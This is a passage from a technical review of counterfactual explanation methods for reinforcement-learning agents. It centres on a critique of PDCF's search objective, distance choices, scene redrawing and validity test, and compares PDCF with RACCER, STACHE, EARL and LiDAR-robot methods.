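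The ideal weight here is 0.625, which gives a step of exactly 2.2. This weight differs from scene to scene and isn't known in advance, so it makes sense to raise $\lambda$ gradually. A search that starts at 0.1 and checks the action after each small increase would stop just past 0.625, with nearly the smallest change possible.

It has to check the action, though, and not only the gap. Samadi and colleagues write the full search as

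$$\tilde\sigma^* = \arg\min_{\tilde\sigma}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\left(M^S(\tilde\sigma) - \tilde a\right)^2 + \|\tilde\sigma - \sigma\|_2.$$

Read literally, this lets $\lambda$ grow without limit, so the penalty on any remaining gap does too. In the example, the step would approach 3, which is more than a third longer than necessary.

### What happened when Samadi and colleagues varied the weight

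Samadi and colleagues use a formula that raises $\lambda$ during the search, but they report an experiment that compares three fixed values. The table gives the validity of the resulting counterfactuals.

| Task and agent | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, A2C | 97.38% | 93.75% | 47.88% |
| Highway, DQN | 87.38% | 56.38% | 23.00% |
| Highway, PPO | 97.38% | 84.00% | 22.25% |
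| Roundabout, A2C | 68.00% | 55.88% | 26.38% |
| Roundabout, DQN | 60.63% | 29.63% | 20.13% |
| Roundabout, PPO | 86.75% | 73.50% | 30.62% |
| Pong, A2C | 76.00% | 35.15% | 33.43% |
| Pong, DQN | 89.27% | 33.91% | 33.91% |
| Pong, PPO | 91.77% | 55.52% | 33.54% |

PDCF measures validity on the teacher, so a counterfactual can fail because the student imitates the teacher poorly or because the search stopped short of changing the student's action. Presumably only $\lambda$ differs between the columns, so the decline from left to right comes from the search, as in the two-feature example. These searches probably kept $\lambda$ fixed, since its starting value would have mattered little if each search had raised it until the student switched.

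Samadi and colleagues present the result as a trade-off, since lower values of $\lambda$ also alter the images less. For the PPO agent on the highway, the share of changed pixels falls from 1.94% to 0.43%. This makes the low values look better than they are, because a small change that leaves the action the same isn't a counterfactual, and a low average may just mean that many searches hardly changed the image. The formula doesn't limit $\lambda$ to 0.99, or even to 1, and a higher value might have raised the disappointing figures for the roundabout.

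Overshooting the smallest change that flips the student's action has one advantage: the result is less sensitive to errors in the student's imitation of the teacher. Suppose the student flips at 2.2 and the teacher at 2.4. The student's exact minimum would fail on the teacher, while the step of 2.495 would work on both.

The lowest validity figures in the table are oddly close to one divided by the number of actions: 33.4% in Pong, which has three actions, and 20.1% in driving, which has five. That would happen if the scenes hardly changed, the experimenters drew each target at random from all the actions, and a target that matched the agent's existing choice counted as a success. The written definition of validity rules out such successes because it requires the teacher's action to change. Samadi and colleagues do not explain how they chose the targets, so this is only a guess. If it is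 right, the figures for 0.99 are also too high: PPO's 97.38% on the highway would become about 96.7%, and A2C's 68% on the roundabout would become 60%.

### Turning an action into a number

The formula subtracts the target from the student's output as if both were single numbers. But a driving student has five outputs and its target is an action such as "Left", so anyone applying the formula has to decide how to encode the target.

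Numbering the actions from 0 to 4 would not work. The order is arbitrary, and the number of the highest-scoring action changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. A common solution is to write "Left" as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and compare that with the student's five probabilities. The squared gap is then at most 2, so the best changed list lies at most $2\lambda$ from the original. At $\lambda = 0.1$ that limit is 0.2, which may well be too short to change most decisions. Samadi and colleagues' formula does not specify the encoding, so it is unclear whether this is why 0.1 did so badly.

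Comparing probabilities has two further drawbacks. The search keeps pushing the probability of "Left" towards 1, although the student switches as soon as "Left" is the most probable of the five actions, which might happen at 0.3. And when the probability of "Left" is close to zero, small changes to the scene barely affect it, so the gradient nearly vanishes and the search can get stuck at the start. Students of DQN agents should be affected most, since their temperature of 0.01 trains them to give one action almost all the probability even when the teacher's Q-values are close. As expected, they have the lowest validity in both driving tasks at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.99, but in Pong at 0.99 the A2C agent's student has a lower validity than the DQN agent's.

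A hinge loss avoids changing the input more than is needed to switch the student's action. The loss grows with the amount by which the target action's score trails the highest other score, and it is zero once the target action leads by a small margin. In the two-feature example, replacing the squared gap with a hinge that reaches zero at 2.2 gives the loss $\lambda \max(0,\, 2.2 - r) + r$. Any $\lambda$ above 1 then produces a step of exactly 2.2, so $\lambda$ no longer needs careful tuning.

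### Few changed pixels can hide many changed features

The choice of Euclidean distance also affects which features change. In the example, the smallest Euclidean change that raises the score by 2.2 moves $x_1$ by 1.32 and $x_2$ by 1.76. Under the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute changes, the smallest change moves $x_2$ alone by 2.75, because each unit of $x_2$ adds 0.8 to the score and each unit of $x_1$ adds 0.6.

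| Change | Euclidean distance | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ by 1.32 and $x_2$ by 1.76 | 2.20 | 3.08 |
| $x_2$ by 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Each change is the smallest by one of the measures, but they differ a lot as explanations. A person can take in one changed fact more easily than two, and with 24 features the Euclidean search may change all of them slightly. Undoing some of the changes after the search doesn't always help. In the successful search at $\lambda = 0.99$, undoing the change to $x_1$ leaves a rise of only 1.60, and the action flips back. That counterfactual therefore needed both changes, although a different one would have left $x_1$ unchanged.

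Samadi and colleagues attribute the Euclidean distance to Wachter and colleagues, who recommend the Manhattan distance and use the squared Euclidean distance mainly to show what can go wrong. Samadi and colleagues also say they prefer sparse changes, but their evidence for sparsity is a count of changed pixels, which is a poor measure of how many numbers change in the object list. Moving every car by a fraction of its length changes only a few pixels at each car's edges, while moving one car across the road changes all the pixels where it was and where it ends up. Counting the changed numbers in the list would test sparsity directly.

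PDCF's illustrated counterfactuals tend to change several things. To turn the A2C agent's "Faster" into "Idle", PDCF moves the cars in front and in the left lane closer and gives them a leftward velocity. For "Slower", it places one car behind the agent and another in front, each with a sideways velocity. Perhaps the agent would not have slowed down for either car alone, but we can't establish that with a Euclidean search.

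### The choice of units

An object list contains both positions and velocities, and the distance adds changes in them together, so the result depends on their units. If positions are in metres and speeds in metres per second, moving a car by 10 metres counts as much as changing its speed by 10 metres per second, which is a far more drastic change on a motorway. With positions in kilometres, the same move would add only 0.01 to the distance, and the search would change positions before it changed any speeds.

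Wachter and colleagues demonstrate this problem in an experiment on law students. Grade averages vary over a much smaller range than entrance-test scores, so the plain squared Euclidean distance treats a large change in a student's grades as small. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, the search proposed a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6 to reach an average prediction. Another student's counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6. Dividing each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation produced sensible grades, and the first student's counterfactual became a grade average of 2.9 with a test score of 34.1.

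The distance they recommend is

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the typical distance of its values from their median. Features that vary a lot in the data become cheap to change, and a few extreme values have little influence on the scale. With this distance, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and only the test score changed, to 34.9.

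This formula would need an adjustment for driving because cars mostly stay in their lanes, with a sideways velocity of zero. If more than half the recorded values are zero, the median absolute deviation, which the formula divides by, is also zero. Sideways velocity is one of the features that PDCF's counterfactuals rely on most. Samadi and colleagues do not say how they scale the object list, so their reported distances are hard to interpret as amounts of change on the road.

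Features that can take only certain values cause a separate problem. In the law-school data, race is coded as 0 or 1, and the unrestricted search proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by fixing race at 0 in one search and at 1 in another, then keeping the closer result. The same method could keep cars in the middle of their lanes, but it needs a separate search for every combination of cars and lanes, which means 81 searches for four cars and three lanes.

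### Several equally good answers

A search that returns one counterfactual can miss others that are just as close. Wachter and colleagues suggest using the different local minima reached from random starts as a set of explanations. This takes no extra computation, but the starts may all lead to the same minimum, and nobody can tell whether the set is complete.

For small discrete problems, it is possible to find every nearest counterfactual. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes an exact search that queries the agent itself rather than a student. It measures distance by adding the absolute differences of numerical features to the number of categorical features that differ. The search checks all states one step from the original, then all those two steps away, and so on, continuing only through states in which the agent's action stays the same. It can't miss a nearest counterfactual,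 because the earlier states on a shortest path to it are all closer to the original and so must keep the original action.

In one of the paper's examples, a simulated taxi has reached its passenger, and the student's action is to pick the passenger up. Moving the taxi one cell changes the action, as does putting the passenger at a different landmark, and each change has a distance of 1. The action therefore depends on both positions, but a method that reported only one counterfactual would reveal only one of these dependencies. Changing the destination doesn't affect the action, which is sensible for a pickup.

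Even an exact search depends on how people describe the state. If the passenger's landmark is a category, every other landmark is one step away, but if it is a number, landmark 3 is three steps from landmark 0. Elashkin and Grumberg leave this choice to the user and note that it changes which states count as neighbours.

PDCF's object list is too large for a complete search. With 24 numerical features, 48 states are one step away, 1,152 are two steps away and over two million are five steps away. But the student is small enough to run on a few million lists, so an exhaustive search on a coarse grid could test whether the gradient search misses nearer counterfactuals. Samadi and colleagues do not report such a test.

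### When actions are continuous

Many agents choose a quantity, such as a steering angle, instead of picking from a list. Two runs of the search will hardly ever give exactly the same angle, and almost any change to the scene alters the angle slightly, so "a different action" is too weak a requirement. Samadi and colleagues propose a threshold: a changed list counts as a counterfactual if

$$\left|M^S(\sigma) - M^S(\tilde\sigma)\right| > \delta.$$

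The experiments use only agents with discrete actions. The definition would need more work for continuous actions because it ignores the direction of a change. If a car steers at 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.3, then −0.25 and 0.45 both qualify, although one turns left and the other right. PDCF's final check also requires teacher and student to choose the same action, which two continuous outputs would almost never do without some tolerance.

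A range of acceptable actions avoids both difficulties. It also suits vague requests, such as the ones for more conservative behaviour that Kim and colleagues let users make. Remman and Lekkas (2025), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, set a lower limit $B_0$ and an upper limit $B_1$ for each output $\hat y$. Their loss is

$$y_{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } B_0 \le \hat y \le B_1, \\ \min\left(|\hat y - B_0|,\, |\hat y - B_1|\right) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

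which is a hinge loss with two sides. "Reverse without turning much", for example, becomes a forward speed between −1 and 0 and a turning speed between −0.2 and 0.2.

Their agent drives a small wheeled robot using laser measurements of the distance to the nearest object in 180 directions. DiCE, an existing counterfactual tool, returned noise when they ran it directly on these measurements, much as a pixel search does. Their method instead searches over arrangements of up to five imaginary obstacles, each described by its shape, position, orientation and size, and calculates what the laser would measure if they were there. This calculation has no convenient gradient, so they use a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 arrangements, scores each by feeding the resulting measurements to the agent, and recombines and randomly alters the best ones, keeping the population at 100 for up to 100 generations.

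This method resembles PDCF without the student. It changes meaningful objects and runs the original agent on every candidate, which rules out imitation errors but makes the search slower. Two of its searches took 40 and 206 seconds. The same approach should work for the simulated cars if the simulator renders each candidate scene for the teacher. The advantage of PDCF's student is that it provides a gradient, which the search uses to adjust all 24 numbers at once.

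Remman and Lekkas also recreated some of their counterfactuals with cardboard boxes. With no obstacles and the goal straight ahead, they asked what would make the robot reverse, and the method placed an obstacle directly in front of it. When they put a box there, the robot began by reversing. These searches gave closeness to the original scene a weight of zero, so they found obstacles that would change the action, but not the smallest change that would. In a third experiment, they asked why the robot turned left around a box. In all 100 counterfactuals that made it turn right, the added obstacle was on the left. This search penalized distance from the original scene, although the signs in the printed formulas would reward it. The result was the same with the weight set to zero, so the probable misprint doesn't affect the conclusion.

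In another, less reassuring test, the robot reversed when it faced a large box, and Remman and Lekkas looked for a scene that would make it drive forward and crash. The counterfactual added more obstacles in front, which makes little sense as a reason to go forward. When they placed a second box to match, the robot moved forward at first, then manoeuvred back and forth and drove round both boxes. The counterfactual correctly predicted the next action but not what followed, and PDCF has the same limit.

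Surrogates can also handle continuous actions. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses linear model trees, which divide the input space into regions and fit a linear formula in each. Finding the nearest counterfactual within one region is about as easy as in the two-feature example. Remman and Lekkas point out that the method can propose physically impossible inputs when features depend on one another, as neighbouring laser measurements do.

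Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, change a whole sequence of actions instead of the state. Given a recorded run, such as an hour of insulin doses, they look for a similar sequence that earns a higher return. They maximise

$$G(\tau') - \lambda \sum_i \frac{|a_i - a'_i|}{|a_i| + \delta},$$

where $G(\tau')$ is the return of the new run $\tau'$, $a_i$ and $a'_i$ are the old and new actions at step $i$, and $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Here a larger $\lambda$ keeps the result closer to the original, the opposite of its effect in PDCF. Because the distance is relative, doubling a small dose costs about as much as doubling a large one, and any dose at a moment when the patient originally received none is extremely expensive.

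In a simulated Moon landing, their method found a run with a higher return for 81% of the recorded runs. Rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so a higher return is weak evidence that the changed actions caused the improvement.

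## Redrawing the changed scene and testing it on the original agent

The search ends with a changed object list, but the teacher accepts only images. To test the change on the teacher, PDCF has to turn the list back into four images of the scene, because the teacher takes a stack of four frames as input.

### From an object list to four images

Samadi and colleagues say their framework transfers both the original and the changed list to the teacher's input space, but they do not describe how. Drawing a single image should be easy if the simulator lets a program place the cars, since the simulator already draws all its images from the cars' positions. Not every simulator allows this; the experiments in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* needed an extra function to put a simulated bike-sharing system into a chosen state.

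The other three images are harder to redraw because they show the recent past, while the object list describes only the present. In the earlier example, the car's gap to the agent was 30, 29, 28 and 27 metres in the four images. If the search shortens the last gap to 12 metres, several different stacks of four images could end with that final image.

| How the program fills the earlier images | Gap in the four images (metres) |
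|---|---|
| Keep the original ones | 30, 29, 28, 12 |
| Repeat the new one | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Shift every image by 15 metres | 15, 14, 13, 12 |
| Trace the car back, closing by 3 metres per image | 21, 18, 15, 12 |

The first stack shows a car leaping towards the agent, and the second shows one travelling at exactly the agent's speed. The third keeps the original closing speed. Only the last can express a change of velocity, which is something PDCF's search often proposes. If $\tilde p$ is a car's new position, $\tilde v$ its new velocity and $\Delta t$ the time between images, then the car's position $k$ images earlier is

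$$\tilde p_{-k} = \tilde p - k\,\Delta t\,\tilde v.$$

This assumes a steady velocity, and can fail even when the velocity is steady. For example, a car in the leftmost lane that is moving right would be drawn on the verge in the earlier images. The images may also fail to show a very slow drift. If a pixel covers half a metre and a car drifts 10 centimetres between images, all four may be identical, even though the student received the drift as an exact number. The teacher might then keep its action only because the change isn't visible in the images.

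A safer approach would be to put the altered cars on the road three steps earlier and run the simulator forward, saving an image at each step, so that the motion follows the simulator's physics. The cars might not end up exactly where the search placed them, so the program would have to extract the object list again at the end and give the student the updated list. Samadi and colleagues do not mention such a step.

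In Pong, the student's list contains no velocities, so whoever redraws the scene has to choose the ball's direction. In the later version of the paper, arrows on the Pong pictures mark the ball's path over the stack, so the teacher's input included some motion, but the search didn't determine it. If the teacher's response depends on the ball's direction, the same changed list can pass the test with one direction and fail it with the other.

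In SAFE-RL, their later method, Samadi and colleagues name the agent's dependence on past states as a difficulty in its own right.

### The rule for a valid counterfactual

Let $s$ be the redrawn original scene and $\tilde s^*$ the redrawn version of the changed list $\tilde\sigma^*$, and let $M^T$ and $M^S$ now stand for the actions that teacher and student choose. PDCF accepts a counterfactual if

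$$M^T(s) \neq M^T(\tilde s^*) = M^S(\tilde\sigma^*).$$

In the changed scene, the teacher must switch from its original action to the one the student picks. If the teacher picks "Faster" in the original scene and the target is "Left", the main possible outcomes are as follows.

| Student, changed scene | Teacher, changed scene | Accepted? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Yes | The teacher changed as the student predicted |
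| Left | Faster | No | The change affected only the student |
| Left | Slower | No | The teacher changed, but to another action |
| Faster | Faster | No | The search fell short for both |
| Faster | Left | No | The teacher switched before the student did |
| Right | Right | Yes | Both changed, but to the wrong action |

Two of the rejected outcomes are real counterfactuals for the teacher. When it switches to "Slower", the changed scene shows what would have made it slow down, and when it switches to "Left" before the student does, the search has found what the user asked for. Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that changing the teacher's action is enough by the usual definition, but they add the second condition to check the distillation too. Their single percentage therefore combines whether the teacher changed its action with whether the student predicted the new one. Reporting these separately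 would be more useful and would need no extra computation.

The formula accepts "Right" because it doesn't include the target action. This does little harm if the explanation is labeled "Right", but a user who asked about "Left" still has no answer.

Using the redrawn original instead of the images the teacher received makes oddities in the redrawing less likely to cause a difference in the teacher's actions, because they affect both scenes. But the teacher may act differently on the redrawn original than it did on the real images, and then the counterfactual explains a decision the teacher never made. Comparing the teacher's actions on the real and redrawn images would reveal this.

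PPO and A2C agents assign a probability to each action. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and draws one at random each time, two draws from identical images differ 48% of the time. The test therefore has to compare the most probable actions. Samadi and colleagues define the teacher's best action as its most probable one when they train the student, so they presumably do the same here.

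### What a pass leaves open

A pass proves that the teacher picks different actions for these two sets of images, and this proof doesn't depend on the quality of the student. This is PDCF's main strength compared with methods that explain only a surrogate.

Passing the test does not prove that the change is the smallest that would work on the teacher. Suppose the gap to the car in front is 30 metres, and the teacher slows down when it falls below 20 metres, but the student only below 15. The search shortens the gap to just under 15 metres, the teacher slows down too, and the counterfactual passes. A reader would think that the agent tolerates shorter gaps than it does. If the student instead slowed down below 24 metres, the search would stop just under 24, the teacher would carry on, and the counterfactual would fail. The test therefore detects a student that switches too early but not one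 that switches too late.

From a counterfactual for one highway scene, Samadi and colleagues conclude that the A2C agent changes lane only when the time to collision with the car ahead (how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed) is extremely small. They suggest that an engineer could fix this by moving the discount factor closer to 1, so that the agent looks further ahead. But the conclusion requires that the teacher would have stayed in its lane at a slightly longer time to collision, and passing the test on the original agent doesn't show that. The engineer may therefore be retraining the teacher to correct a habit that only the student has.

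Once a counterfactual has passed the test on the teacher, a program can look for a smaller change with little computation. It redraws the scene halfway between the original and the changed list and runs the teacher on it. If the teacher's action has already switched, the program keeps the halfway scene as the new counterfactual and tries a smaller change. Otherwise it tries a larger one. Ten rounds of halving locate the switch to within about 1.5 centimetres along a 15-metre change. A still smaller change might exist in some other direction, but the result would at least lie on the teacher's own decision boundary.

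The rule also does not check whether the student and the teacher chose the same action in the original scene. Suppose the teacher picked "Faster" and the student picked "Slower". The search then looks for the point where "Slower" turns into "Left". If both networks then pick "Left" in the changed scene, the counterfactual passes, even though the search never looked for the point where "Faster" turns into "Left". Requiring $M^S(\sigma) = M^T(s)$ before starting the search would remove such cases.

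The two networks can also choose the same new action based on different cars. In the A2C agent's counterfactual for "Slower", with one car behind and another in front, the teacher's choice might depend only on the car in front, while the student's depends on both. A program could check this by undoing the change to one car at a time and querying the teacher again, which takes two extra queries when two cars have changed. If the teacher still chooses "Slower" without the car behind, that car doesn't belong in the explanation.

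### What the test discards

PDCF discards every candidate on which teacher and student disagree, so the remaining explanations are not a fair sample of the teacher's behaviour. A teacher might, for example, brake whenever the lane markings on the right disappear from the picture. The student cannot learn this because its object list contains no lane markings. Candidates from such scenes will tend to fail, because the student links braking to the positions of other cars and the candidates therefore move those cars instead. The candidates that pass will mostly come from scenes where the teacher reacts to other cars, so a collection of them would make the teacher look more sensible than it is.

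The failures are worth keeping because they are direct observations of the teacher's behaviour. If the student slows down for a car 12 metres ahead but the teacher accelerates towards it in the redrawn scene, an engineer may well care more about that result than about any of the passes.

Validity, like fidelity, needs a baseline, because some candidates will pass by chance. If the teacher picks "Slower" in 60% of crowded scenes, a search for "Slower" that only crowds the road will pass about 60% of the time, even if its student imitates the teacher badly. A fair baseline would move cars at random by similar distances and count how often the teacher picks the target action.

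### Does editing positions guarantee plausibility?

In the first version of their paper, Samadi and colleagues call PDCF "the first method that guarantees the plausibility of generated CF explanations". They contrast it with methods that generate images directly. When they ran one of these on Pong, it drew two paddles for the player on the right.

PDCF can't make that mistake, because its object list has one entry for each paddle, and the redrawn picture therefore contains one of each, correctly shaped. It can't produce smeared cars or half-erased balls either, so the guarantee holds for errors of this kind.

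The published objective has no term that penalises overlapping cars or a car leaving the road. If two 5-metre cars are in the same lane with their centres 8 metres apart, moving the rear one forward by 6 metres makes them overlap by 3 metres. The objective penalises this exactly as much as moving the car 6 metres backward. Moving a car in the outer lane 2 metres sideways could put half of it on the verge. The search can also produce a speed above the limit, or a car that slides sideways without moving forwards. The distance term discourages large changes, but many of these violations require only small ones.

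Testing on the teacher doesn't catch scenes with overlapping cars either, because a neural network returns an action for any images of the right size. The teacher will have seen few or no such scenes in training, so its action there may have little to do with how it normally drives. Such a counterfactual would pass the validity test but mislead the user about how the teacher behaves in ordinary traffic.

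### What constraints would add

The simplest constraints set limits on single numbers. After each step of the search, the program resets any speed above the limit to the limit, and any position beyond the edge of the road to the edge. Constraints between cars need an extra term in the objective, such as

$$\mu \sum_{i<j} \max\left(0,\; \ell - |x_i - x_j|\right)^2,$$

where the sum covers pairs of cars in the same lane, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the positions of their centres along the road, $\ell$ is the smallest gap allowed between them and $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\ell$ at 6 metres, two centres 2 metres apart cost $16\mu$, and centres at least 6 metres apart cost nothing.

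These terms would make the search harder. A gradient search moves cars in small steps, so it can't move one car past another in the same lane without overlapping them, and a strong penalty would block that move. Random starts help because some begin with the cars in a different order. The changes would also get larger on average, and some searches would find nothing. This tradeoff is reasonable because the lost counterfactuals describe scenes that could not occur.

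A program could also leave the search unchanged and filter its results. The driving reward penalizes crashes, so the simulator must already detect at least the agent's own collisions, and a similar check could reject results with overlapping cars. Filtering is easier to add than new terms in the objective, but the user gets no explanation when the filter rejects a result.

Rules like these are one way to define plausibility, but research on classifiers often uses a statistical definition. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains classifiers using counterfactuals produced by a search like that of Wachter and colleagues. It calls a counterfactual plausible if it almost certainly belongs to the distribution of inputs in the target class. Under this definition, a scene that makes a driving agent pick "Left" would be plausible only if it resembled the scenes in which the agent normally picks "Left".

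A classifier's training data can stand in for that distribution, but an agent starts with no such dataset. In AIhub's interview *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Jasmina Gajcin points out that researchers could record the agent's play instead, but that the recordings are unlikely to cover a counterfactual in which the agent has a different goal. A statistical test based on a cautious agent's play would also reject a scene with a car 3 metres ahead at full speed, although the scene breaks no rule and another driver could cause it at any moment.

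Rules seem better for an engineer looking for faults, because faults are likely to occur in situations the agent rarely encounters. A typical scene might be more helpful to a passenger who wants to understand an everyday lane change.

### States the agent could reach

A scene can obey every rule and still be one the agent cannot reach. In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic argue that two states may have very similar features but be many actions apart. For instance, a counterfactual could move the goal to another square when no action in the game moves the goal. They also suggest that the environment can supply the missing rules. A program that changes a state only by taking actions in the simulator never breaks the simulator's rules and never changes one feature without changing the others that depend on it.

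*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) turned this suggestion into a method. Instead of editing the state, it searches for a sequence of actions $A$ that leads from the current state $x$ to a state $x'$ where the agent picks the target action $a'$. It needs the agent's outputs and access to the environment, but not the agent's weights. It scores each sequence on three criteria, and lower is better on each.

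Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The second criterion, which Gajcin and Dusparic call fidelity, measures whether the agent itself would be likely to take this path. It has nothing to do with the agreement between student and teacher that the same word describes in distillation. The formula is

$$F(x, A) = 1 - \prod_{i} \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q(x_i, \cdot)\right)[a_i],$$

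where $a_i$ is the $i$-th action of the sequence and $x_i$ the state in which the agent takes it. Their example is an agent that has to collect either a red or a blue key and then open a door. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading if the agent always goes for the blue one.

The formula works poorly when Q-values are close together. In the earlier example with three nearly equal Q-values, the best action gets a probability of only 0.34, although a DQN agent always picks it. After three such steps, the path the agent is certain to take scores 0.96, close to the worst value of 1. A low temperature, like the one used in distillation, would correct this.

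The third criterion, stochastic certainty, concerns chance events on the way:

$$S(x, A, a') = 1 - P\left[M(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\right].$$

Here $M$ is the agent's policy and $A(x)$ is the state that results from taking the actions in $A$. RACCER estimates the probability by running the sequence ten times and counting how often the agent then chooses $a'$, so the estimate is always a multiple of 0.1.

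The search uses a weighted sum of the three scores. It builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for every action. In each of 300 rounds, it walks down the tree, favouring branches that have scored well while still exploring rarely visited ones, and then tries every action from the state it reaches. Afterwards, it discards all states in which the agent doesn't pick the target action and returns the best of the rest. Any counterfactual it returns is therefore valid, but it may not find one.

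### How reachability fares in small games

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which learns to translate a state into a similar one where the agent acts differently. They used two games. In the first, played on a five-by-five grid, the agent must shoot a dragon from the same row or column with nothing in between. It can chop down trees and walls that block the way, but these may grow back. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a grid with icy squares, where a move sometimes leaves it standing still.

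| | Dragon game: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon game: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that returned a state | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Returned states that were realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reachability (lower is better) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

In Frozen Lake, all of GANterfactual-RL's states were realistic, which in this game meant only that they contained an agent and a goal. Yet almost none of them turned up within 20 actions of the original state. GANterfactual-RL's reachability score was 1.00, the value Gajcin and Dusparic assigned when they could not find a state in a tree of the agent's possible futures up to 20 actions deep. GANterfactual-RL was built for images, not small grids, so its scores may not be typical of the method, but they do show that a state can be legal without being reachable within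 20 actions.

Some of RACCER's failures to return a state are informative, because they occur when a well-trained agent would never take the target action. For example, if the dragon stands at the right edge, the agent has no reason ever to move left. In the dragon game, RACCER found nothing in 123 of 500 cases, but 80 of these were of this kind, leaving 43 real failures. In Frozen Lake, only 5 of the 77 failures were real. However, for an agent with a tenth of the training, RACCER returned a state in only 43.5% of Frozen Lake cases, and engineers most need to examine badly trained agents.

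Whether reachability is desirable depends on the question. Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher" from "you will get the loan if you increase your income". PDCF produces the first kind of explanation, and RACCER produces the second, which psychologists call prefactual. A driver asking why the car didn't change lane just now wants to know which feature of the present scene mattered. A scene with the lorry 15 metres closer can answer that even if no action by the car would lead to it, as long as the scene could occur in some traffic. Because the car can't steer the other vehicles, RACCER could only make it drive on until suitable traffic came along, by which time everything else on the road would have changed too.

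### A comparison on bike sharing

In August 2026, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* introduced EARL, a software library that runs GANterfactual-RL and three variants of RACCER on the same agent. The first variant uses the tree search. RACCER-Advance looks for future actions with a genetic algorithm, and RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and looks for different past actions. Rewind comes closest to combining the two kinds of question, because its explanations describe what the agent could have done earlier to be in a different position now.

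The agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme. It receives 38 numbers, including each station's stock and capacity, the weather and the type of day. Each action specifies which station to take bikes from, which to bring them to and how many to move, up to ten. The reward penalises shortages heavily and each transferred bike slightly. For the test, the researchers picked 100 of the 306 states the agent had encountered, choosing those where the best action was much better than the worst.

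A counterfactual was plausible if no station held or lent out more bikes than its capacity and each station's shortage stayed below its capacity.

| Method | Plausible | Time per counterfactual | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL, adapted | 82% | 0.00073 seconds | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 191.2 seconds | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 100% | 34.8 seconds | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 100% | 70.7 seconds | 59% |

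The 100% figures follow from the design, since these methods only visit states the simulator produces. The 82% depends on how many rules the test includes. Doubling the total number of bikes in the city would break none of the three rules if every station had room for the extra bikes.

GANterfactual-RL needed about 16 hours of training according to the text, or 50,000 seconds (about 14 hours) according to the results table. With that training time included, it would have to generate roughly 1,400 to 1,700 explanations before it had used less time overall than RACCER-Advance. Once trained, however, it takes about a millisecond per explanation, while RACCER-Advance takes about half a minute, a difference that a user waiting for an answer will notice.

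All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, but the test was lenient. It set no target action, so moving seven bikes instead of eight counted as a different decision. The last column shows a drawback of using the simulator to make changes. When the agent acts, time passes and the whole system changes, so even the RACCER variant that changed the fewest features altered about 12 of the 38. Some of those changes presumably had nothing to do with the agent's new choice, and a user can't tell which.

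EARL includes no distillation method, so it provides no figures for PDCF, but its results suggest that editing meaningful quantities doesn't guarantee plausibility. The original GANterfactual-RL works on images, while EARL's version works on the 38 numbers, much as PDCF's search works on an object list. EARL's version also trains a second network to tell its states from real ones, which makes its results more realistic, and PDCF's objective includes nothing that does this. Even with this network, its states broke at least one of three simple rules in 18% of cases.

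## Decision trees as summaries and as surrogates

A counterfactual that passes the test on the teacher describes only one decision in one scene. An engineer who has to approve a driving agent would rather know how it drives in general, for example how close it gets to slower cars before changing lanes. Samadi and colleagues suggest learning this by comparing the counterfactuals of several agents in the same scene or by fitting a decision tree to many counterfactuals from one agent.

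### Time-to-collision

Both methods convert positions and velocities into times-to-collision. For a car ahead in the same lane,

$$TTC = \frac{\text{gap}}{u_{agent} - u_{ahead}}.$$

If the agent drives at 30 metres per second and the car 30 metres ahead drives at 25, the time-to-collision is 30/5 = 6 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 20 metres per second, the time-to-collision drops to 3 seconds, although the gap is still 30 metres. If the car ahead is faster, the two will never collide.

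The conversion produces a quantity that drivers understand, but it discards information. A gap of 10 metres that closes at 2 metres per second and a gap of 100 metres that closes at 20 both give 5 seconds, but an agent may well treat them differently.

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Samadi and colleagues consider a highway scene in which the DQN, A2C and PPO agents all pick "Faster". The agents' counterfactuals for a lane change show a difference that can't be seen from their actions in this scene. The DQN agent would change lane at a longer time-to-collision with the car ahead than the other two, and the A2C agent would do so only at an extremely short one. They conclude that the DQN agent is the most cautious.

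That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because an agent can also avoid a crash by braking. An agent that slows down at 8 seconds and changes lane only at 3 is arguably more careful than one that never slows down and changes lane at 5. The comparison would have to include counterfactuals for "Slower" and more than one scene.

The first version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion. The DQN agent chose "Idle" in a scene where the PPO agent moved left, and Samadi and colleagues called the PPO agent more cautious. They may have retrained the agents between versions. The October version still recommends a harsher collision penalty for the DQN agent, which makes little sense now that it is the more cautious agent.

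### From counterfactuals to if-then rules

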